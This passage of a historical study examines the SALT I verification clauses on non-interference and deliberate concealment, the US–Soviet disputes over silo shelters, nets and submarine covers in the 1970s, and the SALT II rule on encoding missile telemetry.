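In paragraph 2, each side promises "not to interfere" with the other's national technical means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1", so the promise protects only lawful monitoring. A government that wanted to jam a receiver could argue that the receiver was operating unlawfully, and the agreements named no court or neutral body to decide whether it was.

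The State Department's only example was interference with a verification satellite in orbit, and the department did not specify which acts would count. Destroying the satellite obviously would, and jamming a radio receiver would also fit the ordinary meaning of "interference". Jamming is much easier, since, as SIPRI points out, stopping a camera satellite requires a physical attack, while a jamming signal can defeat an antenna.

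The ban on interference does not cover building a weapon that could attack satellites. Elsewhere in the ABM Treaty, the two sides promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defenses based at sea, in the air or in space. They could have banned anti-satellite weapons in the same way, before anyone used one, but they did not. Either side could therefore develop one, as both did, and fire it at its own targets as long as it left the other's monitoring satellites alone.

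Koplow (2014), in *An Inference about Interference*, argues that this freedom has since shrunk. Destroying a target in orbit leaves a cloud of debris, and orbits are now so crowded that the debris will eventually interfere with a satellite that some treaty protects. Koplow concludes that many anti-satellite tests are already illegal under promises not to interfere. The argument is weaker for 1972, when much less was in orbit. It also requires "interfere" to cover damage that a government can foresee but does not intend, and the 1972 text is unclear about that.

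Paragraph 3 applies only to "deliberate" concealment, but paragraph 2 doesn't use that word, so read literally, an accident could break the promise not to interfere. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, however, lists "unintended interference" among the matters for the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), the private US–Soviet body for questions about compliance. The State Department took this to mean that Article XII prohibits only intentional interference and that the two sides would discuss accidents. This seems the better reading, since the treaty lists questions of compliance separately among the SCC's responsibilities.

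The distinction mattered because the owner of a damaged satellite often cannot tell an accident from an attack. For example, a new Soviet air defense radar might transmit on a frequency that overloads the receiver on a passing American satellite. American engineers would know only that the receiver stopped working over a certain region. If the United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation, Moscow would have to deny it, but if the United States raised the matter in the SCC as possible unintended interference, Soviet engineers could change the frequency without admitting to anything. The Americans would still have to reveal roughly when and where the receiver failed, which might also reveal what it was listening to.

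The SCC had no power to decide who was right. Under Article XIII it could "consider" questions, and each side would supply information "on a voluntary basis". Until the commission existed, the arms control delegations or ordinary diplomats would do its work. If discussion failed, the aggrieved side could withdraw from the agreement by giving six months' notice and stating which extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. On paper, the promise not to interfere with the other side's means of verification, including its satellites, stayed in force during those six months.

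### Five questions about a roof

Paragraph 3 prohibits "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means" of compliance with the agreement. It then adds an exception, which is that the duty "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". These two sentences can be turned into five questions:

1. Has the state taken a measure that conceals something?
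2. Is the concealment deliberate?
3. Does it impede the other side's national technical means?
4. Does it make it harder to check compliance with a provision of this agreement?
5. Is it part of a current practice in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul?

The state has broken its promise only if the answer to the first four questions is yes and the answer to the last is no. These questions can be hard to answer. Suppose, for example, that an American satellite photographs a metal roof over a Soviet missile silo in 1974.

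The roof over the silo is clearly a concealment measure, since the camera can no longer see the silo. It is less clear whether the concealment is deliberate. The builders put the roof up on purpose, but that cannot be enough, or every building with a roof would qualify. The Soviet government will probably say that the roof keeps snow off the concrete. American analysts cannot observe its intentions, so they have to look for indirect evidence, such as whether the roof comes off once the concrete has set, whether silos in milder regions have roofs too, and whether the roof is larger than the weather requires. A roof can both keep off snow and block cameras, and the agreement does not specify whether concealment has to be the main purpose.

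The word "impede" covers more than "prevent" would have. But a roof that stays up for two weeks of a year-long construction project impedes very little, because the satellite can photograph the hole before and after. The Soviet side might also argue that a roof does not impede verification if other American instruments can supply the missing information. The Americans would find this hard to answer, because they would have to explain what their instruments could not do. Perry notes a related problem, which the US arms control agency had raised publicly, that exposing a violation may do more harm than good if it reveals the technique that detected it.

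The fourth question depends on what the roof might be hiding. If the Americans had already counted this silo, the roof does not hide an extra one. But the Interim Agreement also prohibited converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones, and the two sides agreed not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. A roof could easily hide such work. For a silo five meters wide, that increase is only 50 to 75 centimeters, close to the limit of what HEXAGON's camera could resolve even with a clear view. But if both width and depth grow by 15 percent, the silo's volume grows by a factor of 1.15³, or about 1.52, which leaves room for a much larger missile.

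The exception for current practices would let Soviet builders keep putting roofs like this one over silos if they had done so before the agreement, even if the purpose had always been to block cameras. The exception would be pointless if it covered only practices that concealed nothing.

Paragraph 3 gives no date for "current" practices, although the ABM Treaty elsewhere refers to certain radars operational or under construction "on the date of signature". The sensible reading is that "current" refers to practices in May 1972, because otherwise a state could introduce a new method of concealment, keep it up for a few years and then call it current. Even on this reading, there was no agreed record of practices in 1972. American analysts could compare the roof with their old photographs, but Soviet officials knew much more about what Soviet builders had been doing.

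It is also unclear how far a state could extend an old practice. For example, if builders had covered one silo in ten before 1972, the exception might or might not have let them cover every silo afterward. It protects "practices" rather than particular structures, which suggests that some expansion was allowed. But covering every silo would conceal far more than the Americans had accepted when they signed.

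The exemption covers only construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, which are all kinds of work on a weapon or its launcher. Storage, flight testing and routine operation are not exempt, so a net over a finished silo with a missile ready to launch would not be allowed under the exemption, even if using nets was a long-standing practice.

Changing a few details of the example changes the outcome:

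| What the satellite photographs | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A new kind of roof over a finished silo, with no apparent use except to block the view | A violation |
| A roof over a silo under construction, identical to roofs in photographs from 1970 | Exempt as a current practice |
| The same kind of roof, but twice as large and still there after the work ends | Open to dispute, because the practice has changed |
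| A roof over a garage for a mobile ICBM | No violation of the Interim Agreement, which did not limit mobile missiles |
| A roof over a tank factory | No violation, because neither agreement limited tanks |

The United States had declared that it opposed the deployment of mobile ICBMs, but this declaration was not a provision of the agreement, and paragraph 3 protects only the verification of compliance with provisions. The Soviet Union could therefore hide a mobile ICBM from American satellites without violating paragraph 3, unless doing so also hid something the agreement limited.

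Submarines raised the same questions as silos. SIPRI's *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1973) gave roofing over submarine pens as an example of forbidden concealment. The American delegation was evidently worried about this, because six days before the signing it made a statement headed "Covered Facilities" that stressed the importance of Article V to "fitting out or berthing submarines", the stages at which a satellite has its best chance to count them. If a shipyard had always assembled submarines indoors, however, the exception allowed it to continue. The legality of a roof could therefore depend on what the shipyard had done before 1972. The published record lists the American statement as unilateral and gives no Soviet reply.

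The SCC could also discuss these disputes. Article XIII names interference but not concealment, though it also covers compliance in general and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The State Department told Nixon that this included concealment. In the roof example, the Americans could describe what they had seen and ask for an explanation, and the Soviet side could choose whether to give one.

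### What neither side had to do

The promise not to hide things deliberately was much weaker than a promise to show them. Neither government had to open its factories, let foreigners travel near its missile bases or publish its plans. Nor did it have to open a silo when a satellite passed overhead, or announce a missile test so that the other side could listen. It could still keep a weapon secret by ordinary means, such as building it indoors, if it had built weapons that way before.

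Neither side had to declare how many weapons it had, either. The Soviet side preferred to leave such matters to national means of verification, as an exchange about test ranges in the negotiating record shows. The ABM Treaty allowed testing at "current" test ranges without naming them. According to the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompany it, the American delegation named its own two ranges and the one it believed the Soviet Union had, in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation did not confirm or deny this, but replied that national means made it possible to identify the ranges.

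The agreements required one side to notify the other in only one case. When a new submarine began sea trials as a replacement for older launchers, its owner had to start dismantling those launchers and give "timely notification", under procedures that the SCC would work out. Satellites could probably have observed the dismantling anyway, but notification told the other side where to look and which launchers to subtract from its count.

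The agreements protected monitoring equipment from interference and also exempted it from a limit on radar size. In Agreed Statement F, the two sides promised not to deploy phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, above a certain size. This was meant to stop either country from building the radar network for a nationwide missile defense under the pretense of another use. The limit was a potential of three million watt-square meters, equivalent to an antenna of 300 square meters with an average power of 10 kilowatts. Larger radars were allowed for missile defense within the treaty's limits, for early warning of an attack, for tracking objects in space and "for use as national technical means of verification".

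Without this exemption, the treaty might have banned some of the equipment that the two sides needed to monitor compliance. However, the exemption depends on what a radar is for. Analysts can work out a radar's potential, but a large radar that observes foreign missile tests looks much like one that guides interceptors. The State Department acknowledged that radars above the limit had an inherent capacity for missile defense, regardless of their intended purpose. A government that wanted an extra radar could therefore label it a means of verification, leaving the other side to dispute that claim.

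### For and against the vague wording

Perry thought the "carefully ambiguous" wording of the verification clause had resolved none of the underlying uncertainties. A government could narrow its view of which monitoring was permissible and then interfere with the rest. It could also use the exception for construction practices to hide a weapon, or disguise work on it as innocuous building. In 1976, the director of the US arms control agency indicated that the United States would not accept ambiguities and unilateral statements in future agreements. By 1977, Americans were complaining that the Soviet Union had taken unfair advantage of what they called the "grandfather clause".

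An evader can benefit from ambiguity even if the truth eventually comes out. As Perry observed, new weapons take years to develop, so a state caught after deploying some of them may already have much of the advantage it wanted. A dispute over whether building a roof counts as a current practice could use up some of those years. Meanwhile, the other side would suspect a violation but have no clear case of one, and Perry doubted that a democracy would start an expensive arms buildup on that basis.

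The main reply is that more precise wording might have prevented an agreement. A CIA text written before the treaty explained that Soviet officials would not agree explicitly to anything that looked like an infringement of territorial sovereignty. It predicted that a treaty would address the matter by referring to national technical means and international law, which was close to the eventual wording. SIPRI's later study mentions that vagueness also avoided long arguments over arbitrary limits and left room for new technology.

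SALT II, the successor treaty signed in 1979, offers some evidence that the two governments did not regard the missing definition as a mistake. When they negotiated it, they had several years of experience with the clauses and were defining other terms at great length, but they again left national technical means undefined.

This reply works better for the monitoring equipment than for the exception. A list of instruments would have exposed secrets on both sides and gone out of date with the next satellite. A list of building practices would have been more useful, since its purpose would have been to record the practices of 1972. The Soviet Union would probably not have supplied one, as it would not even state how many silos it had. But the negotiators could have added "on the date of signature" after "practices", as they did for radars, without revealing anything about either side's weapons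 or satellites. That would have settled which year's practices counted, though the two sides could still have disagreed about what those practices were.

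## Covers over missile silos and other disputes about concealment

The first dispute about covers over missile silos under the 1972 agreements concerned American silos. Since 1962 the United States had been putting shelters over its Minuteman ICBM silos to keep out the weather during construction and modernization. These shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet. From 1973, crews hardening the silos against nuclear attack used prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve of the larger shelters were in place at any time, and each stayed over its silo for between ten days and four weeks, depending on the weather. The figures come from a July 1979 State Department report, an appendix to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

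The Soviet Union objected to the shelters through diplomatic channels in 1973 and raised the issue in the SCC in January 1975. It argued that the shelters could count as deliberate concealment, which Article V of the Interim Agreement forbids, and that the United States should stop using them. American officials replied that the shelters were strictly for environmental control. According to the Defense Department paper attached to Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum, crews needed them to cure and bond concrete and to do certain kinds of welding.

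This reply relied on the word "deliberate" in Article V. The exception for current practices would have been harder to use, because earlier American shelters were much smaller. American officials also disagreed about when the large ones appeared. The State Department dated them from 1973, but the Defense Department wrote that eight shelters of a new design had come into use in 1972, without giving a month. The large shelters were arguably a current practice only if crews were using them before the signing in May 1972. Soviet analysts, who had only their photographs, would have found the date even harder to establish.

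The shelters impeded verification only briefly at each silo, but over time they covered many more silos than were covered at any one moment. If an average of eight shelters were up and each stayed for 19 days, the middle of the range, crews would have covered about 150 silos a year and most of the 1,054 American launchers in six years. The work also altered the silos, and the two sides had agreed to limit increases in silo dimensions.

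Soviet officials could perhaps have learned the shelters' purpose from American newspapers, but they were unlikely to accept this as an answer. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner on the SCC from 1977, described a similar problem to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The Soviet side had also asked about 177 abandoned American missile launchers, although most now belonged to private owners and any Soviet official could have driven out to see them. The Soviet side insisted on using its national technical means, and Buchheim said it would never admit that the treaties provided for verification by reading *Time* magazine.

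The Soviet objection was probably partly tactical. Buchheim told the senators that the Soviet side liked to raise about as many compliance questions as the Americans did, so that it would not be the only one defending itself. But the Soviets complained about the shelters at least a year before the United States formally complained about Soviet concealment. The Americans had, however, begun asking about Soviet launch-control silos by June 1973. Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor, considered the shelters the only "real and legitimate" compliance question that Moscow had raised.

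### From smaller shelters to none

At the early 1975 SCC session, the Americans offered to change how they used the shelters as part of a settlement of other disputes, according to Kissinger's *Meeting of the National Security Council* (1975), a briefing memorandum for President Ford. Graybeal, then the US commissioner, later told senators that tying one compliance question to another was a mistake.

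The United States did not change the shelters until early 1977, when it cut their size by almost half. By then the two sides had explicitly confirmed that neither should use shelters over ICBM silos that impede verification. The smaller shelters were still nearly twice as large as the 700-square-foot shelters of the 1960s, and the Soviet side said that they still hindered its national technical means. The Americans answered that they had always complied with the agreement and did not need to do anything more.

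The SALT II negotiations changed the dispute in November 1978. The new treaty was going to limit launchers for missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads, which Minuteman III did and Minuteman II did not. The Soviet side said that it had trouble telling the two missiles' silos apart and that the shelters made this worse. The Interim Agreement had not limited multiple warheads, but under SALT II the shelters could hide something that the treaty limited. The United States said it was prepared to give up the shelters, and it stopped using them in May 1979. The hardening work had been going on for about six years by then, so the concession may have been minor.

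The two sides then recorded a common understanding in SALT II that neither would use shelters over ICBM silo launchers if they impede verification by national technical means. Because this rule concerned a shelter's effect, it avoided the question of the builder's intent, which had stalled the Minuteman dispute. SALT II also directed the SCC to consider cases where one side unintentionally impeded verification, while the ABM Treaty had mentioned only unintended interference. A government could now object to a shelter without accusing the other side of bad faith.

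The rule applied only to silos, however, not to shipyards, factories or equipment in the open at a test range. The two sides also had little chance to see whether it worked, because the United States had already given up its shelters and SALT II never entered into force.

### Soviet covers in 1974 and 1975

American analysts had followed Soviet concealment since the 1960s. During 1974 they saw it increase substantially around strategic weapons programs, and Kissinger listed the main examples for Ford in March 1975. The Soviet Union had a plausible defense for each of them under the terms of Article V and Article XII:

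| What American analysts had seen | Main difficulty in calling it a violation |
|---|---|
| Canvas and nets over equipment, launch pads and revetments (protective banks) at the Plesetsk and Kapustin Yar test ranges | The covers apparently hid a mobile ICBM, which the Interim Agreement did not limit |
| Sheds over rail spurs at a missile factory | The Interim Agreement limited launchers, not the production of missiles |
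| Covers over submarine hull sections at the Severodvinsk shipyard | Covering them may have been a current construction practice |
| Covers over a missile storage area at the Sary Shagan ABM test range | The ABM Treaty limited launchers at test ranges, not stored missiles |
| Dummy submarines | A decoy does not cover anything |

Kissinger was surest of the motive for the rail sheds, which he wrote were "clearly intended to deny" photographic coverage. But he did not list the factory among the places where the Americans had asked the Soviet side to stop concealment. He gave no reason, though a likely one is that no provision of the Interim Agreement depended on what came out of the factory. The Soviet Union could therefore hide its trains deliberately and still comply with Article V.

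Ford and his advisers looked at photographs of the covers on 5 March 1975, according to the National Security Council's minutes (1975). Ford asked whether a cover at a test range was itself a violation. William Colby, the CIA director, said it was an ambiguity, because the Soviet Union had not agreed to refrain from developing mobile missiles. Carl Duckett of the CIA added that similar nets had been in place before the 1972 signing, so Moscow could also argue that it was not changing its practices. Soviet crews had since removed one of the nets, and new satellite photographs showed only an empty revetment. Duckett said that whatever had been in it was movable, which meant that, unlike a silo, it could be gone before the net was removed.

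Kissinger said at the same meeting that deploying a missile under netting, as opposed to testing it there, would undoubtedly violate the agreement. If the missile was mobile, it is hard to see which provision he had in mind, since he had just pointed out that the 1972 agreements did not cover mobile missiles. Graybeal said there was no evidence of any such deployment.

No one was sure what the dummy submarines were for. One was made of rubber and had a bend in it. Colby guessed that it was a decoy for bombers, while Duckett thought it might be part of a test. Kissinger said he did not know what it violated. Dummies would have made little sense as a way to evade the limit on submarines, since any that fooled the Americans would have raised their count of Soviet submarines. A dummy could in principle stand in for a real submarine that had left port, but the analysts had evidently recognized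 these as dummies.

### The American protest

The United States protested at a special session of the SCC, held from 28 January to 13 February 1975. It asked the Soviet side to stop the concealment at the three test ranges and at Severodvinsk, and said it was worried about an expanding pattern of concealment. Soviet officials denied that there was such a pattern or that any of the examples violated either agreement. They said that activities at test ranges were outside the scope of the Interim Agreement, and in at least one case they claimed to be unable to find the activity in question. That claim may have been evasive, or the American description may have been too vague to follow, since a precise one would have revealed what the satellites could see.

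By early March there were signs that the Soviet Union had cut back on concealment. In April, American analysts concluded that some of the practices had stopped and that the pattern of concealment was no longer expanding. The US commissioner closed the discussion and said his government would not reopen it as long as Soviet actions were consistent with the agreements.

The reported cutback came within weeks of the protest, which suggests that the protest had some effect. In October 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* went further, concluding that vigorous American pursuit of the issue in the SCC had halted the expansion. The committee had access to classified records, so its opinion deserves some weight. But American officials thought the nets at the test ranges were connected with flight tests of a new mobile missile.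 If those tests were ending, many of the nets would have come down anyway.

It may have helped that the protest was private, since a government can take down a net more easily if nobody outside the room knows that another government asked it to. Buchheim thought that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in a confidential meeting, where the word "cheating" did come up, but reacted badly to the same accusation in public. In January 1975 the Soviet commissioner complained about American press articles that had speculated about violations before the session opened.

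### Covers at submarine yards

Public accounts of the submarine covers were more dramatic than the classified ones, and apparently less accurate. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, described canvas and planking over large parts of the facilities for building and refitting missile submarines at Severomorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, and at Khabarovsk, in Siberia. Kissinger's memorandum names Severodvinsk, a shipbuilding city on the White Sea. Severomorsk was the headquarters of the Soviet Northern Fleet, so the study probably confused the two similar names. Neither Kissinger nor the Defense Department mentioned Khabarovsk. The covers were real, but the official descriptions refer only to hull sections under construction.

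The Soviet side invoked the current-practices exception for only one item on Kissinger's list, submarines. It told the SCC that its construction practices had not changed and that American shipyards also made extensive use of covers. The second claim was partly right by Kissinger's own account, since he reminded Ford that the United States had overhauled submarines in covered facilities for years and did not have to change this. American analysts could have checked the first claim against their old photographs of Severodvinsk. The Defense Department paper recorded the Soviet claim without disputing it, which might mean that the photographs supported it or did not show enough to refute it.

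If Soviet workers had covered some hull sections before 1972 and more in 1974, both the Soviet claim of past practice and the American claim of an expanding pattern were true, and the exception was unclear about such cases. The covers did less harm to verification than the dispute might suggest, because a submarine has to leave the building hall before it can go to sea. They mainly deprived the Americans of early warning of how many submarines were coming. They could also have affected the count of submarines "under construction", which had already caused trouble in 1972.

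### The net of 1977

In early 1977, American analysts noticed a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range, where crews were converting the silo's launcher. The State Department did not identify the range, but the Heritage Foundation presumed that it was Plesetsk, where the Soviets tested the SS-16 mobile missile.

The United States first raised the net in the SALT II talks, which were already dealing with deliberate concealment. It also said that the net could impede verification of the Interim Agreement's limit on increases in silo dimensions. The Soviet Union maintained that the agreement's provisions did not apply to the activity, but Soviet crews took the net down.

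The argument that test ranges were out of scope was weaker here than it had been for mobile missiles in 1975, because the agreement regulated test silos to some extent. In an agreed statement, the two sides had promised not to increase the number of test and training launchers significantly, and to build or convert launchers at test ranges only for testing and training. The separate limit on silo dimensions referred to "modernization and replacement", which may or may not include converting a silo used only for tests.

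The Soviet side could have made a better argument from the exception, which covered existing conversion practices. Duckett had told Ford that nets at the test ranges were older than the agreement. If Soviet crews had hung nets over silo conversions before May 1972, this net was probably legal even if its only purpose was to block the view. The Americans reported no such Soviet argument. Perhaps Moscow did not want to claim an exception because that would have meant conceding that the agreement applied to its test ranges.

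The net appeared around the same time that the United States reduced the size of its own shelters. The State Department did not describe the two events as a trade, but the Americans were in a better position to object to a cover over a Soviet silo once they had agreed that neither side should use shelters that impede verification.

### Whether the clause had failed

A Heritage Foundation study concluded from these episodes that the exception "virtually invites circumvention". It argued that the Soviet Union had made the agreement's central provisions on verification practically worthless without directly violating the agreement. The study also pointed out that the government had said concealment was no longer expanding, not that it had stopped. This reading was fair, since in 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expected Moscow to continue nearly all of its existing concealment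 and deception practices and possibly to try new ones.

The officials replied that none of the concealment had prevented the United States from verifying compliance with either agreement. Buchheim assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that, in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviet practice had stopped or later information had eased the concern. He added that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance.

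Both statements date from the months when the Carter administration was trying to get SALT II through the Senate, so the officials had a strong motive to be reassuring. But Kissinger had reached much the same conclusion four years earlier, when he told Ford in a top-secret memorandum that there was no evidence of any violation of the basic provisions. The memorandum is better evidence than a public statement, though it is not disinterested either, since Kissinger also advised Ford to give Senator Henry Jackson, the leading critic of the talks, nothing to use against the next agreement. The Defense Department paper was slightly less reassuring. It agreed that the concealment had violated no specific provision, but warned that it might have become a substantial threat to American security if nobody had challenged it.

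The officials' claim is more convincing for silos and submarines than for test ranges. Covers of the kind seen in 1974 could delay an accurate count of silos or submarines but not prevent it. At a test range, a net could hide a missile that nobody had seen before. Hiding it might have mattered a great deal to American security, but it did not prevent verification, since the 1972 agreements did not limit such a missile. The officials and their critics were therefore partly answering different questions. The officials asked whether they could still check compliance with the agreements, while the Heritage Foundation asked what else the Soviet Union might be doing.

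They also drew opposite lessons about wording. The Heritage Foundation wanted future provisions spelled out precisely and argued that a government that conceals something should have to prove that it is legal. Under this rule, the United States would have had to prove to Moscow that the Minuteman shelters covered only wet concrete. Graybeal thought the negotiators had been "smart" not to define deliberate concealment too closely, because a list of forbidden measures would encourage the other side to design around it. The net of 1977 gives him some support, since the Americans could object to it at once without first checking whether nets were on a list.

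The Intelligence Committee pointed out that without SALT II, the Soviet Union would be free to use unrestrained concealment and deception. This comparison with having no treaty seems to be the right one for judging whether the clause was worthless. The clause had not stopped the Soviet Union from hiding things, but it gave the United States grounds to complain, and at least some of the covers came off after the United States complained. American complaints about concealment continued, and *Soviet noncompliance*, a later US report, lists concealing the association between an ICBM and its launcher among the issues under SALT II.

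### Habit or evasion

American officials mostly explained the Soviet covers as habit. Colby attributed the dummy submarines to a liking for secrecy, and recalled that the Soviet military had once complained that American officers shared too many military secrets with their own civilians. Graybeal told senators that secrecy was a national asset to the Soviets, who expected something in return for giving any of it up. He did not believe they would enter an agreement they would have to break to reach their military objectives. The sheds at the missile factory fit this explanation, because they hid something that the agreement did not limit. But such a habit could also make evasion easier, since a forbidden item is easier to hide in a country that covers many permitted ones.

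The declassified papers do not settle the matter. They are American records of what the satellites photographed and what Soviet delegates said in Geneva, and many passages are still censored. They include no Soviet order to build a shed or hang a net, and so no Soviet statement of why it was done.

How the disputes ended is not evidence of motive either. The Heritage Foundation suggested that Moscow removed the net in 1977 simply because it had finished the tests it wanted to hide. That is possible, but the United States also halved its shelters and then gave them up while denying that it had done anything wrong, so treating such concessions as evidence of guilt would implicate both countries.

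The covers themselves are somewhat better evidence. A shelter that stays up longer in bad weather is probably there because of the weather, and Soviet analysts could have checked for this pattern by comparing their photographs with weather reports from Wyoming and North Dakota. A net keeps out neither rain nor cold, so the Soviet crews who hung one over a silo in 1977 were probably trying to block the view, though not necessarily to hide a violation.

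## Encoded missile telemetry

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements to engineers on the ground, partly because little of it will be left to examine afterward. Anyone in range with a good enough receiver can record this signal, called telemetry, but encoding it hides the measurements, much as a cover hides an object from cameras. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history published by the US National Security Agency, describes telemetry as a critical source on Soviet missiles under development. Analysts used it to estimate how much a missile could lift, how far it would fly and how its guidance worked.

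### What the signals reveal

Telemetry can help analysts estimate the weight of a missile's payload, which no camera can measure. Suppose an upper stage burns 50 kilograms of propellant a second and expels the gas at 3,000 meters a second. Multiplying the two gives a thrust of 150,000 newtons. If an instrument on board measures an acceleration of 15 meters per second squared, the stage and everything it carries weigh 150,000 ÷ 15, or 10,000 kilograms. Repeating the calculation at the moment the engine stops gives the weight of the payload plus the empty stage.

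Changes in acceleration can also reveal the release of warheads. A missile with several warheads usually drops them one at a time from a small maneuvering stage. If a 2,000-kilogram stage releases a 200-kilogram warhead, the same thrust accelerates the stage about 11 percent faster. An analyst who sees three such increases has good evidence of three warheads, or at least of practice for releasing them.

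Encoding hides the measurements, but a receiver can still pick up the transmission, whose frequency shifts with the missile's speed, and radars can still track the flight. An analyst can work out the acceleration from either, but acceleration gives only the ratio of thrust to weight. Above the atmosphere, a stage twice as heavy that burns propellant twice as fast accelerates in the same way. If the stage in the example really burned 55 kilograms a second, it weighed 11,000 kilograms, and an analyst could not detect the difference from its path.

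An American official likewise told Robinson (1979, *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*) that if encoding hid the fuel-flow data, it would be hard to determine a missile's range, launch weight or throw-weight. He added that the Soviet Union was using a one-time code. Such a code combines the data with a random key that the sender never reuses, so an eavesdropper without the key has no pattern to analyze.

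Even unencoded telemetry was hard to interpret. An intercontinental missile sent about 50 channels of data, according to Robinson, and the channels were not labeled. Bernard writes that analysts had to recognize the signal as telemetry, connect it to a particular test, work out what each channel measured, and then determine how the numbers represented the measurement.

To intercept telemetry, the United States had to listen at the right moment from the right place. Soviet test missiles flew from Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, to the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific. In the late 1960s the United States installed the HARDBALL collection system on Shemya Island, Alaska, to listen to the end of these flights. Stations in Iran covered the launch site until the United States lost them in early 1979. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a meeting of SALT opponents that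 the Iranian stations had monitored the site around the clock and had alerted other systems when a test was under way. He thought spy planes could not replace them because planes could not stay up all day or carry tons of equipment.

### Why the 1972 text left encoding open

Article V of the Interim Agreement prohibited deliberate concealment only where it impeded verification of that agreement. Encoding is plainly deliberate, and the exception for current practices does not cover flight testing. But it was hard to argue that encoding impeded verification, because the agreement limited launchers, which analysts counted in photographs. The agreement also restricted launchers for heavy missiles, but the two sides had never agreed on what a heavy missile was, so telemetry could do little to establish whether a missile counted as one.

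David Brandwein of the CIA was perhaps the first official to worry about encoding under the new rules. In July 1972, two months after the signing, he learned that the US Air Force planned to encode the telemetry from all its missile tests by 1974. In his *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein* (1972), he asked whether this would violate the same prohibition in Article XII of the ABM Treaty. "I am really worried about this," he wrote, and suggested ways to get the Air Force to change its plans. His legal concern was a stretch, because the treaty limited missile defenses and the Air Force mainly tested offensive missiles. But his worry made sense as policy, because the United States could hardly object to Soviet encoding while encoding its own telemetry, and it depended more than the Soviet Union did on intercepting the other side's signals.

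By 1979 the United States held that encoding would breach the Interim Agreement if it impeded verification of that agreement, and that it had not done so. The State Department set out this position in its July 1979 compliance report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published. Officials quoted by Robinson described a stricter position, that neither side could conceal its weapons more than it had when it signed in 1972. They also said that the United States had raised encoding in the SCC and that the Soviet Union had then stopped until its most recent tests. This account is doubtful, because the State Department listed encoding among charges in the press, separately from the questions that either side had raised in the SCC, and Sidney Graybeal, the former US commissioner, did not name it among the eight American complaints he listed for the senators.

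### The SALT II rule

SALT II made telemetry much more important because it limited the missiles themselves, allowing each side to test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing type by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, among other features. The 10 percent error in the upper-stage example would be twice the permitted difference.

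American negotiators first sought a written understanding listing which test data each side could and could not encode, but Moscow rejected it in October 1978, according to Beecher (1978), in *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating*. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, then argued for banning encoding altogether. Officials said he had warned the White House that without a ban he would feel bound to tell the Senate how hard the treaty would be to verify. A list would also have revealed to Moscow which measurements his analysts relied on, a problem that a total ban would have avoided.

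Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, settled on a compromise. On 22 December 1978 they discussed a principle that neither side should deny telemetry when this would impede verification. Gromyko said that disputes could go to the SCC. But Vance reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) that Gromyko had not yet acknowledged that withholding telemetry could ever impede verification, or directly withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to it. As long as Moscow kept to that claim, it could have accepted the principle and still withheld telemetry.

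Vance therefore tried to apply the principle to a specific case the next day. He told Gromyko that the Soviet practice of 29 July, evidently the encoding of telemetry in a missile test, would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978) reports that Gromyko "did not contradict" him and said he would recommend the text to the Politburo. This gave little support to an American interpretation. Graybeal later warned senators that Soviet silence did not mean agreement and left Moscow free to do as it liked. According to Robinson, the Soviet Union tested an SS-18, its heaviest ICBM, with encoded telemetry that December, while Vance was meeting Gromyko.

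The final rule, a common understanding attached to Article XV of the treaty, allows each side to transmit telemetry however it likes, including in code. But neither side may engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information", for example by encoding it, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty.

Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, called this a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He said the Soviet side promised not to encode data covered by the treaty's provisions, then refused to put the things the Americans wanted into those provisions. He went too far in calling the promise meaningless, because the treaty limited launch weight and throw-weight, which analysts need telemetry to measure well. But he was right about everything the treaty did not limit, including accuracy, which Soviet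 negotiators gave as an example of data they could encode.

### Complaining without revealing

The rule did not specify which channels mattered or who would decide. Robinson's official asked how the United States could be certain that no encoded channel was relevant to verification. The Soviet Union could reply that the Americans should identify any channel they needed.

An American complaint about an encoded channel would tell Moscow that American receivers had picked up the channel before it was encoded, that analysts knew what it measured, and that they had no other good source for that measurement. Failing to complain could also reveal something. The same official told Robinson that the United States had a secret method of determining accuracy without telemetry, which would explain why it did not complain more about guidance data. A country testing missiles could exploit this by encoding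 one channel at a time and seeing which ones drew a protest.

Graybeal thought these discussions would be among the most sensitive and dangerous that SALT II would require, and he feared a "slippery slope" in which each explanation led to another question. He also believed that Soviet uncertainty about what the United States could detect was one of the best deterrents to cheating, so he preferred to leave the necessary channels undefined, as he did with concealment in general.

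His approach protected the secrets but made the rule hard to enforce, because a government cannot easily prove that it is missing data without saying which data. Vance's reference to 29 July was a reasonable compromise, because he objected to a whole test without naming a channel. But if Moscow encoded somewhat less the next time, it would not know, or could claim not to know, whether that was acceptable.

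It was also hard to say when losing a channel "impedes" verification, because analysts combined telemetry with radar, optical and other data. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in October 1979 that the United States could check most numerical limits with high or fairly high confidence, but that checking qualitative limits depended on many systems working together. Encoding one channel might matter a great deal, or not at all if a radar could supply the missing data.

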